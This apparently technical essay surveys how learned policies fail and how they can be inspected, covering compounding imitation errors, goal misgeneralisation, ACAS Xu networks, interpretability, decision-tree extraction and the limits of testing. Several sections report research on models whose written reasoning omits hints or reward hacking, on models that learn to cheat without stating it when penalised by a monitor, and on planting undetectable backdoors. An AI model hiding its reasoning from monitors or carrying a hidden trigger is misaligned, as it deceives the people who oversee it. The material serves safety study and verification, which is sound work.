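A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few views from the edge of the road. If a policy trained to imitate the driver drifts a little to one side, it receives images unlike its training data, which makes a second mistake more likely than the first.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits, that a run lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

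cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

The chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator during a run is at most Tε. After the first departure, it could get every remaining step wrong, which adds a cost of at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T²ε. If the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator in one state in 10,000, this limit is 1 for a run of 100 steps and 100 for a run of 1,000 steps.

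Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do produce quadratic growth. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the demonstrator says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data before the process repeats. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, with ε now measured on states the learner visits. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. In a racing game, where the driver can steer back onto the track, u is small. If the agent can delete the only backup or open a door to an intruder, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

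The quadratic bound uses only the policy's error rate, and how pessimistic it is depends on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner minimising the logarithmic loss above can get a guarantee that grows only linearly with T, without further help from the demonstrator. Their result requires a deterministic demonstrator, a single policy for all time steps, and a network that can represent the demonstrator exactly. For demonstrators that act at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general.

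Errors can compound much more severely when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that look harmless. In its experiments, policies that committed to short sequences of actions did better than policies that chose one action at a time. But *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role only with its smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. Larger datasets presumably include more of the situations that a robot drifts into.

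LLM agents also drift from the experts they imitate. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared a small model's attempts to fix software bugs with those of the stronger model it had imitated, and found that the two diverged more as a run went on. They then let the small model begin each task, switched to the stronger one at a random point, and trained on the stronger model's part. The resulting agents solved 13–14% more bugs, in relative terms, than agents trained on complete expert runs. Li and colleagues had a stronger model supply the right action at every turn, as in DAgger. Their 8-billion-parameter agent fixed 29.8% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 26.2% for an agent trained with the best rival method.

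A popular rule of thumb treats errors at different steps as independent, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running LLM agents, calls this a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. Runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the worst runs, which matter most for security.

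### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A reinforcement learner trains on states it reaches itself, so it practices recovering from its own mistakes. It can still learn a goal its designers didn't intend if that goal and the intended one lead to the same behavior throughout training.

The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only thing that earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

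The reward function was correct throughout. In training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so no test on the training levels could have distinguished an agent pursuing one goal from an agent pursuing the other. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where an agent becomes incompetent in a new setting. A burglar could exploit a lock controller that competently pursues the wrong goal more easily than one that fails at random, because its behaviour is more predictable.

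In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then pursued the coin wherever it was. In both cases, though, the researchers knew which feature to vary.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour in a fraction α of training levels, and rewards are scaled so that each run earns between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. If α is 0.001 and training stops within 0.001 of the best possible average reward, this policy counts as a success.

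An alternative to ordinary training is to train the policy against an adversary that looks for levels with the greatest regret, the gap between the reward the policy gets and the reward the best policy would get. If a mouse that should find cheese in a maze has learned to go to a corner instead, the adversary moves the cheese out of that corner. A policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible is provably also close to optimal under any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still failed sometimes. The guarantee also requires a simulator that can generate levels that expose the wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

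*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young (2026), examines what agents do when training has left their preferences open. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another, and tested them in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects. Although the agents had never had to choose between two objects during training, a single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs that hadn't been used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. The experiments used toy mazes, but they show that two agents that have just completed the same training stage can behave differently in new settings because of what they learned earlier.

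### ACAS Xu: one mapping as a table and as 45 networks

In some tasks the training data can cover the possible situations much more thoroughly. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and engineers have built prototypes of it both as a lookup table and as a set of neural networks. The horizontal part of the system uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
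- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

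Engineers computed the table by modelling encounters as a decision problem with known probabilities and penalties, then solving it with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still has 120 million grid points with five scores each. At over 2 GB, it is too large for certified avionics.

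A single 2.4 MB network, trained to imitate the table, chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the grid points. The table has an advisory for every grid point, so the training data had no unvisited regions like those that cause errors in a driving network trained by imitation. This accuracy required a special loss function that penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advisory ranked first. With ordinary squared error, the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 90–94% under the special loss.

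The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues split the job into 45 small networks, one for each combination of a vertical-separation time and a previous advisory. Only one runs for any given state. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents the version that most verification researchers use and proves properties of the networks. Each network takes the five remaining inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. That comes to 13,305 weights and constants per network, or about 600,000 for all 45, which fit in under 3 MB.

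The compressed networks performed about as well as the table in simulated flight. Over 10 million encounters, Julian and colleagues found 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 with their final networks and 1.472 with the table. The networks were slightly faster than the table but reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1% of encounters instead of 2.7%. Networks can outperform the table they imitate because the table uses the nearest grid point, while the networks' scores change smoothly between points.

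These averages can be high even when agreement is poor in the states where the advisory matters most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with a set of certified ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states that were clear of conflict, but on only 57–70% of those that needed a turn. These tables have a finer grid than the one Julian and colleagues describe, which may explain some of the gap.

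Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables without error. They used binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions about the bits of the state, with identical parts stored only once. Each of the five tables shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The diagrams keep only the winning advisory and discard the scores, which the system needs to avoid several intruders at once. For a single intruder, however, the mapping from state to advisory is regular enough to have an exact compact form, much like the reaction plans in Schoppers's block worlds.

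A program can check the whole table entry by entry. It can also run the networks at the same grid points, which is how Julian and colleagues measured the 2.02%. But the networks also accept any distance, angle or speed between those points, and running examples can't cover all of them.

### Carrying history in numbers and in text

ACAS Xu remembers only its previous advisory, and people chose that. A recurrent network learns what to remember. It keeps a vector h and updates it with each percept p, for example by

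h' = max(0, Wh + Up + c),

where training sets the weights W and U and the constants c. Further layers then compute the action from h'. This is the scheme s' = u(s, p), a = g(s') with a learned u and g. A single ReLU can do the door's lockout count:

h' = max(0, h + r − 1000v)

Here r is 1 for a refused badge and v is 1 for a valid one. Each refusal adds one to the count, and a valid badge resets it to zero unless the count has passed 1,000. If the door locks whenever h' is at least 3, this network has the same bug as the hand-written version. A trained network could spread such a count over dozens of unlabeled units.

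In their basic form, LLM agents carry history as text. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, and the program around the model supplies the whole record every time:

1. The program assembles the context, which contains the instructions, the task, and all earlier actions and tool results.
2. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program samples one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the action is complete.
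3. The program reads the action as a tool call, such as a command to run a file or send an email, and carries it out.
4. The tool's result goes into the context as the next percept.

Li and colleagues write this as aₜ ~ π(· | x, a₁, o₁, ..., aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where x is the task, the a's are earlier actions and the o's are the results of those actions. Because the program samples its next action, the same context can lead to different tool calls. The program therefore maps each history to probabilities over actions, and a dangerous call with a one-in-a-thousand chance will probably not appear in a hundred test runs.

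Several commercial models accept about a million tokens of context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that allows 100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000 possible full contexts, compared with 1.2 × 10⁸ grid points in the ACAS Xu table. Most of those contexts are gibberish, but someone who can send the agent a single 200-token email can still choose from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages.

Long runs eventually fill even a large window, and the program then has to shorten the record, often by having a model summarise it. *The Horizon Gap* warns that a summary written to keep whatever helps with the task can omit a restriction that hasn't come up yet. An instruction such as "never send customer data outside the company" can disappear hours before the agent has occasion to break it, and the model then chooses its tool calls from a text without the rule.

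## Reading a learned policy: its internals and programs extracted from it

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its action for any single percept. It is much harder to predict its actions on percepts nobody has tried, or to say which part of a long text led an LLM agent to send an email. To address this, researchers either study the numbers inside the network or train a simpler program to do the same job and read that program instead.

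### Why weights do not read like rules

The small network for the door in the previous section had one unit for fire and another for badges. A single unit can do both jobs:

h = max(0, b − t + 2f), score(unlock) = h, score(lock) = 0.5

This network picks the same action as the larger one in all eight cases, but its unit no longer has a single meaning. The unit's value is 1 when somebody presents a valid badge and there is no fire or tampering, but also when there is a fire and tampering but no badge. An engineer who saw only that value couldn't tell which rule had opened the door.

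Training can also spread one rule over many units. Suppose 40 units each supply a fortieth of the score that opens the door in a fire. An engineer who switches off any one of them will see the door open as before, and might wrongly conclude that the unit does nothing.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it appears to represent several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more things to represent than it has units, so it represents each one as a direction, meaning a pattern of values across many units. A layer of 1,000 units can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. These overlapping directions interfere little with one another as long as few are active at once. If this explanation is correct, reading a network requires finding the directions first.

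*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this account. The best-known polysemantic unit, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it responds to a V shape that both contain. He also reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99–100% of the units in its last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

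These positions differ more in tone than in substance. A person can label every unit in a network and still not be able to predict what the units will do together on a new input, just as people could read each of XCON's 6,200 rules but couldn't predict the effect of changing one.

### Probing and intervening: a network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Some networks learn to play it well through ordinary reinforcement learning, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether one such network plans ahead.

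They began with probing. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some quantity from the network's internal values. Here the quantity was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, or "never" if it wouldn't. The network keeps 32 values for each square in each of its three layers. For each of the five possible answers k, the probe computes a score

wₖ · g,

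where g is the list of 32 values and training sets the 32 weights in wₖ. That makes only 160 weights, which matters because a large probe could work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly. Their predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, which suggests that the network used the time to refine a plan.

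A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's values along the short route, and its weights for a direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the first set by walking the long route, and 80.6% of the second by pushing the box along the long route. Random weights of similar size achieved 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the box intervention worked only 56.2% of the time.

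In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a network of the same design. Each channel holds one value per square. They found that 59 channels store planned moves and 16 store the next action or the positions of objects, but they couldn't interpret the other 21. When they erased what the 59 planning channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

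They then explained how the weights build a plan. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it if it leads to a dead end. When two directions compete for the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other. The network uses the same weights on every level, so this explanation applies beyond the examples in which the researchers found it. It also led them to predict correctly that multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 would let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

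The analysis also showed that the agent's plans don't represent their own length, even though it lost 0.1 points for every step in training. The agent favours short routes because they usually connect a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this weakness to make it choose the longer of two paths. In behavioural tests on ordinary levels, the agent would probably have seemed simply to prefer short routes.

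This is among the most detailed explanations of any policy of its size, but it is still partial. It explains how the policy typically plans, whereas a specification such as "never push a box into a corner that isn't a target" applies to every level. An exception could arise in the 21 unlabeled channels or in an interaction nobody looked for.

### Tracing a language model's computation

Language models are far too large for anyone to inspect channel by channel. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a method that builds a more readable stand-in for parts of the model:

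1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, which do much of its computation. The replacement has far more units, called features, but only a few are active at once, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept.
2. Run a prompt through the model with the replacement in place, and add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. Draw a graph from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output, with a number on each link for how much one feature contributes to the next.
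4. Remove the less important links, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph explains only one output for one prompt, and it doesn't show why the model's attention mechanism moved information from one word to another, because the method takes those movements as given. Without the correction in step 2, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing* chose the same next word as the original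 on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits a network's weights into small pieces that add up to the original, so there is no need to study a stand-in for the network. For each input, training identifies the few pieces that matter. An adversary then searches for any combination of the other pieces whose removal spoils the output, and training penalises the split if it finds one. This test is demanding because it can expose pieces that look unnecessary only because others happen to cancel them. Braun and colleagues split an entire language model this way, including its attention layers, and then edited its handling of emoticons by hand. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, so a trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times as large.

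Researchers also have to interpret the results. *ADAG* (2026) points out that much work remains after a circuit has been found and verified, and uses a language model to group and describe the circuit's features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a more direct approach, turning a model's internal values into sentences. Another Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens (Transformer Circuits Thread, July 2026), picks out a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts the model is reasoning with.

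*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the sentence method, reports that the decoded text indicated the model recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a standard coding test. This matters because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. The post also warns that decoded sentences can contain false claims and vary with the layer they are decoded from, so auditors need independent evidence before they treat one as a finding.

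In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term focus on fully decomposing models. It now concentrates on work that can help within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. For security, I'd treat these methods as a way to find problems. A suspicious feature is a reason to investigate, but finding none doesn't establish that an agent is safe.

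### How far written reasoning reflects the real reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning in English before they act. This text is easier to read than the network's internals, but it is itself an output of the network and may not describe what determined the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in six environments where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to do so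 in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the environments its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

These tests used hints that a model can follow without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the text is more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A model planning a complicated attack would have to do some of the planning in writing. This is a good reason to monitor written reasoning, but it gets weaker as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

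Training against a monitor can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. When Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in 2025 for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same concern about rewarding models for harmless-looking decoded values. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes tracing the circuits behind selected words of the reasoning and looking for mismatches with what the model wrote. This might help, but gaps in circuit tracing would limit the check.

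### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools might close many of these gaps, but there is also a theoretical limit. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that its author can trigger with a special input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection can find. They gave one construction that testing cannot detect and another that cannot be detected even by reading the weights.

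The construction that defeats testing uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. The checker treats an inconspicuous part of each input, such as the last bit of every pixel's brightness, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original would require forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find such an input. This assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. But someone reading the weights might notice the checker.

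The construction that hides a backdoor from someone reading the weights covers a narrower class of models. In one of them, random Fourier features, training draws the first layer at random and then adjusts only the last. A dishonest trainer draws the first layer from a distribution with a hidden pattern along a secret direction. With that direction, the trainer can flip the model's output by changing an input slightly. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the patterned numbers from truly random ones. Under that assumption, an inspector with all the weights and the training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

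This also limits verifiers. A model is robust if small changes to its input never flip its output. Backdoored models are not robust, so a sound verifier never certifies them. If a fast, sound verifier could certify most honestly trained models of this kind, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the assumption rules out. Such a verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest models, even if they are robust.

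One reply is that people rarely use such models. Nobody has proved the same result for a standard network whose layers all train together. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the result to networks that the trainer has passed through an obfuscator, a program that scrambles code without changing what it computes. Their extension requires a much stronger assumption, and a buyer could refuse an obfuscated network. A buyer who doesn't trust the trainer can also train the model themselves, if they have the data and the money.

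Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan offered a different reply in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024): it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest version of the idea applies when inputs are strings of bits and the correct answer f is the parity of some of them, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. Write ⊕ for addition without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. For any string r,

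f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r).

To get an answer for a suspicious input x, the user picks a random r, queries the model on x ⊕ r and r, and combines the outputs. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so the trainer's trigger never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over 15 of them is wrong less than once in a billion. The user doesn't need access to the weights, but the correct answers must have a simple mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions for functions close to linear or polynomial ones, among others. The right action for a camera image or an email has no known structure of this kind.

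Whether a backdoor in a policy can be detected also depends on the policy's form. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender must spot the trigger when it arrives. They proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence always works for general circuits, but they found one that does for decision trees of moderate size. A tree sends each input through a series of comparisons to an endpoint, or leaf, and a defender can see when an input has reached a leaf that almost no other inputs reach.

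### Extracting a decision tree

This suggests keeping the network as a teacher and deploying a tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the best-known method, VIPER. It adapts DAgger, from the previous section, with the trained network as the demonstrator:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. This is the network itself in the first round and the latest tree after that.
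2. Query the network for its action in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
3. Resample the data so that states where a wrong action is costly appear more often.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. If a wrong action costs 100 when an intruder is at the door and 1 when the corridor is empty, the intruder state appears 100 times as often. A small tree can't copy everything, and this steers it towards the decisions that matter. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

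The cart-pole experiment shows the whole process from training to proof. In cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A three-node decision tree, which makes a single comparison to choose between two outcomes, scored the maximum of 200. The solver Z3 then proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. The proof assumes that the cart and pole start almost at rest, and it uses a simplified linear model of their motion.

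The other experiment used a toy version of Pong with one paddle and a wall in place of the opponent. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and, like the network, played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. Within each leaf's region of states, the ball and paddle move according to linear equations, so a formula can describe every possible game for a fixed number of steps. They only needed to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. The proof assumes a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

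Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Adding one node to the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. In both cases Z3 then proved that the controller never loses. Each run took less than five seconds.

Training chose the comparisons in that tree, so learning alone doesn't make a policy unverifiable. A solver can handle a learned tree, and a checker can handle hand-written rules, because both have few cases and each case has a simple description. A network has far more cases to check. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a Pong state can change before the policy's action changes. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network on the same states, four of the five attempts took from 12 seconds to more than ten minutes, and the other ran out of time after an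 hour.

### Smaller trees and mixed ones

VIPER doesn't necessarily find the best tree of a given size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) search for that tree directly by writing the task and the tree as one optimisation problem. A solver then improves the tree until it can prove that no better one of that size exists. With at most seven comparisons, their trees came close to the best possible policy of any size in 8 of 13 small tasks. In seven tasks, the solver proved within two hours that the tree was the best of its size.

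Their results also show a flaw in imitation. In one task, an agent crosses a 12 × 12 frozen lake full of holes. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and their directly optimised tree scored 0.68. The network's route was too complicated for a small tree to copy. VIPER's tree used some of its few comparisons on a part of the lake that the network often crosses but the tree never reaches, which left too few to avoid the holes on its own route. However, direct optimisation requires a complete description of the task and scales poorly. On tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, VIPER still led by 0.80 to 0.43 after two hours.

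Ordinary trees also handle diagonal boundaries badly because each comparison tests only one quantity. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) uses several trees and a linear formula that decides which one to apply. On cart-pole, the resulting policy reduces to one rule: go right if a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed is above −1, and otherwise go left. It matched the network's action more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the best VIPER tree. In a spacecraft-landing game, the best mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215. Verification on cart-pole took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees but up to 336 seconds with eight.

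Agents that work in a team add another difficulty, because an agent's tree may be good on its own but not fit with its partners' trees. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows the trees together, predicting at each stage what the other agents will do. In three simulated environments, these agents coordinated better than agents whose trees were grown separately.

### What a proof about the tree covers

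A proof about an extracted tree doesn't apply to the network it came from. The counterexample in toy Pong didn't affect the original network, but Bastani and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether the network had others. A company that verifies the tree but deploys the network because it performs better has no proof about the policy it is using. Even 99% agreement between the two doesn't help much, since an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where they differ.

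Deploying the tree avoids this problem and may also remove a backdoor. VIPER queries the network only on states that come up during ordinary play, so a trigger that never occurs there will be absent from the tree's training data. But if the harmful behaviour occurs in ordinary states, the tree will copy it.

The tree also needs suitable inputs. The Pong tree takes seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, that another program extracts from the screen. A tree that took raw pixels as input would be enormous. A proof about the tree doesn't cover errors in that extraction, as with the door rule that relied on a camera. For an LLM agent, nobody has a comparable list of numbers that captures what matters in an email.

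Trees quickly become large even with good inputs. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189. Vasic and colleagues found that VIPER trees kept improving up to a depth of 8 on cart-pole and 30 on Pong. A machine can still go through thousands of leaves. In a balanced tree with 9,757 nodes, a person can follow the path to one decision in about 13 comparisons, but won't get an overall picture of the policy from it.

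### Policies that language models write as code

A program can be much shorter than a tree because it can use arithmetic, loops and variables, as Schoppers's plans for toy blocks did. The right program was always hard to find among so many possible ones. Language models have made this search much more practical because they can propose plausible code and revise it based on how it performs.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, a language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go into the next prompt. AlphaEvolve produced a policy for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a job arrives, a function of a few lines scores each machine by comparing the job's demand for processing and memory with what the machine has free. Google reported that this recovers on average 0.7%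 of its worldwide computing resources. Google chose the function over a policy from deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues had a language model write the rules of a game as a Python program, which a conventional planner then used to choose moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. People can also check the program against recorded games, which separates errors in the rules from poor choices of move.

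Once the code is finished, the language model plays no part in the decisions, so people can find out what the policy does without interpreting the model's weights. They still have to check the code, because a model can write a subtle mistake or a deliberate exception as easily as a person can. Search also selects programs by their score, so it may produce a long program full of special cases. If the program is in a general-purpose language such as Python, Rice's theorem applies again, so no checker can answer every question about every program.

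Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a restricted language instead, in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*. Their policies control Karel, a simulated robot that can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. The language model first writes a policy in Python, which is far more common in its training data, and then converts it into Karel's small language. A search procedure then improves the converted program. Karel's world is finite and its programs have no variables, so a checker can in principle follow every run until it ends or repeats a state. However, a policy that has to count refused badges can't store the count in a variable, so its author must keep it somewhere else.

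## What testing can show about rules and about learned policies

People can test any policy, even one that nobody can read. Each test shows what the policy did on one input or in one run. How much it reveals about untested cases depends partly on statistics, which apply in the same way to rule systems and neural networks, and partly on the policy's structure, which gives rules a large advantage.

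### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets. A tester runs it in n situations, which come up independently and as often as they would in real use. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

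If 100 test runs produce no failures, testers can rule out with 95% confidence a failure rate above about 3%, but a rate of 1% remains plausible. To rule out, at the same confidence level, an LLM agent making a dangerous tool call once in a thousand runs, they need about 3,000 runs without one. If one of n runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

According to Katz and colleagues, earlier certification methods for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the system had failed in none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3 ÷ 1,500,000, or two failures per million encounters. This case is hypothetical, because Julian and colleagues did record near-collisions in their simulations. Such a limit may be good enough for many purposes, but the system could still fail every time on some rare inputs.

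For functions whose failure could bring down an airliner, engineers often aim for no more than one failure in 10⁹ hours. By the same formula, showing this takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to about 340 years, during which nobody could change the program.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. They were writing about conventional software, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. In their example, a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

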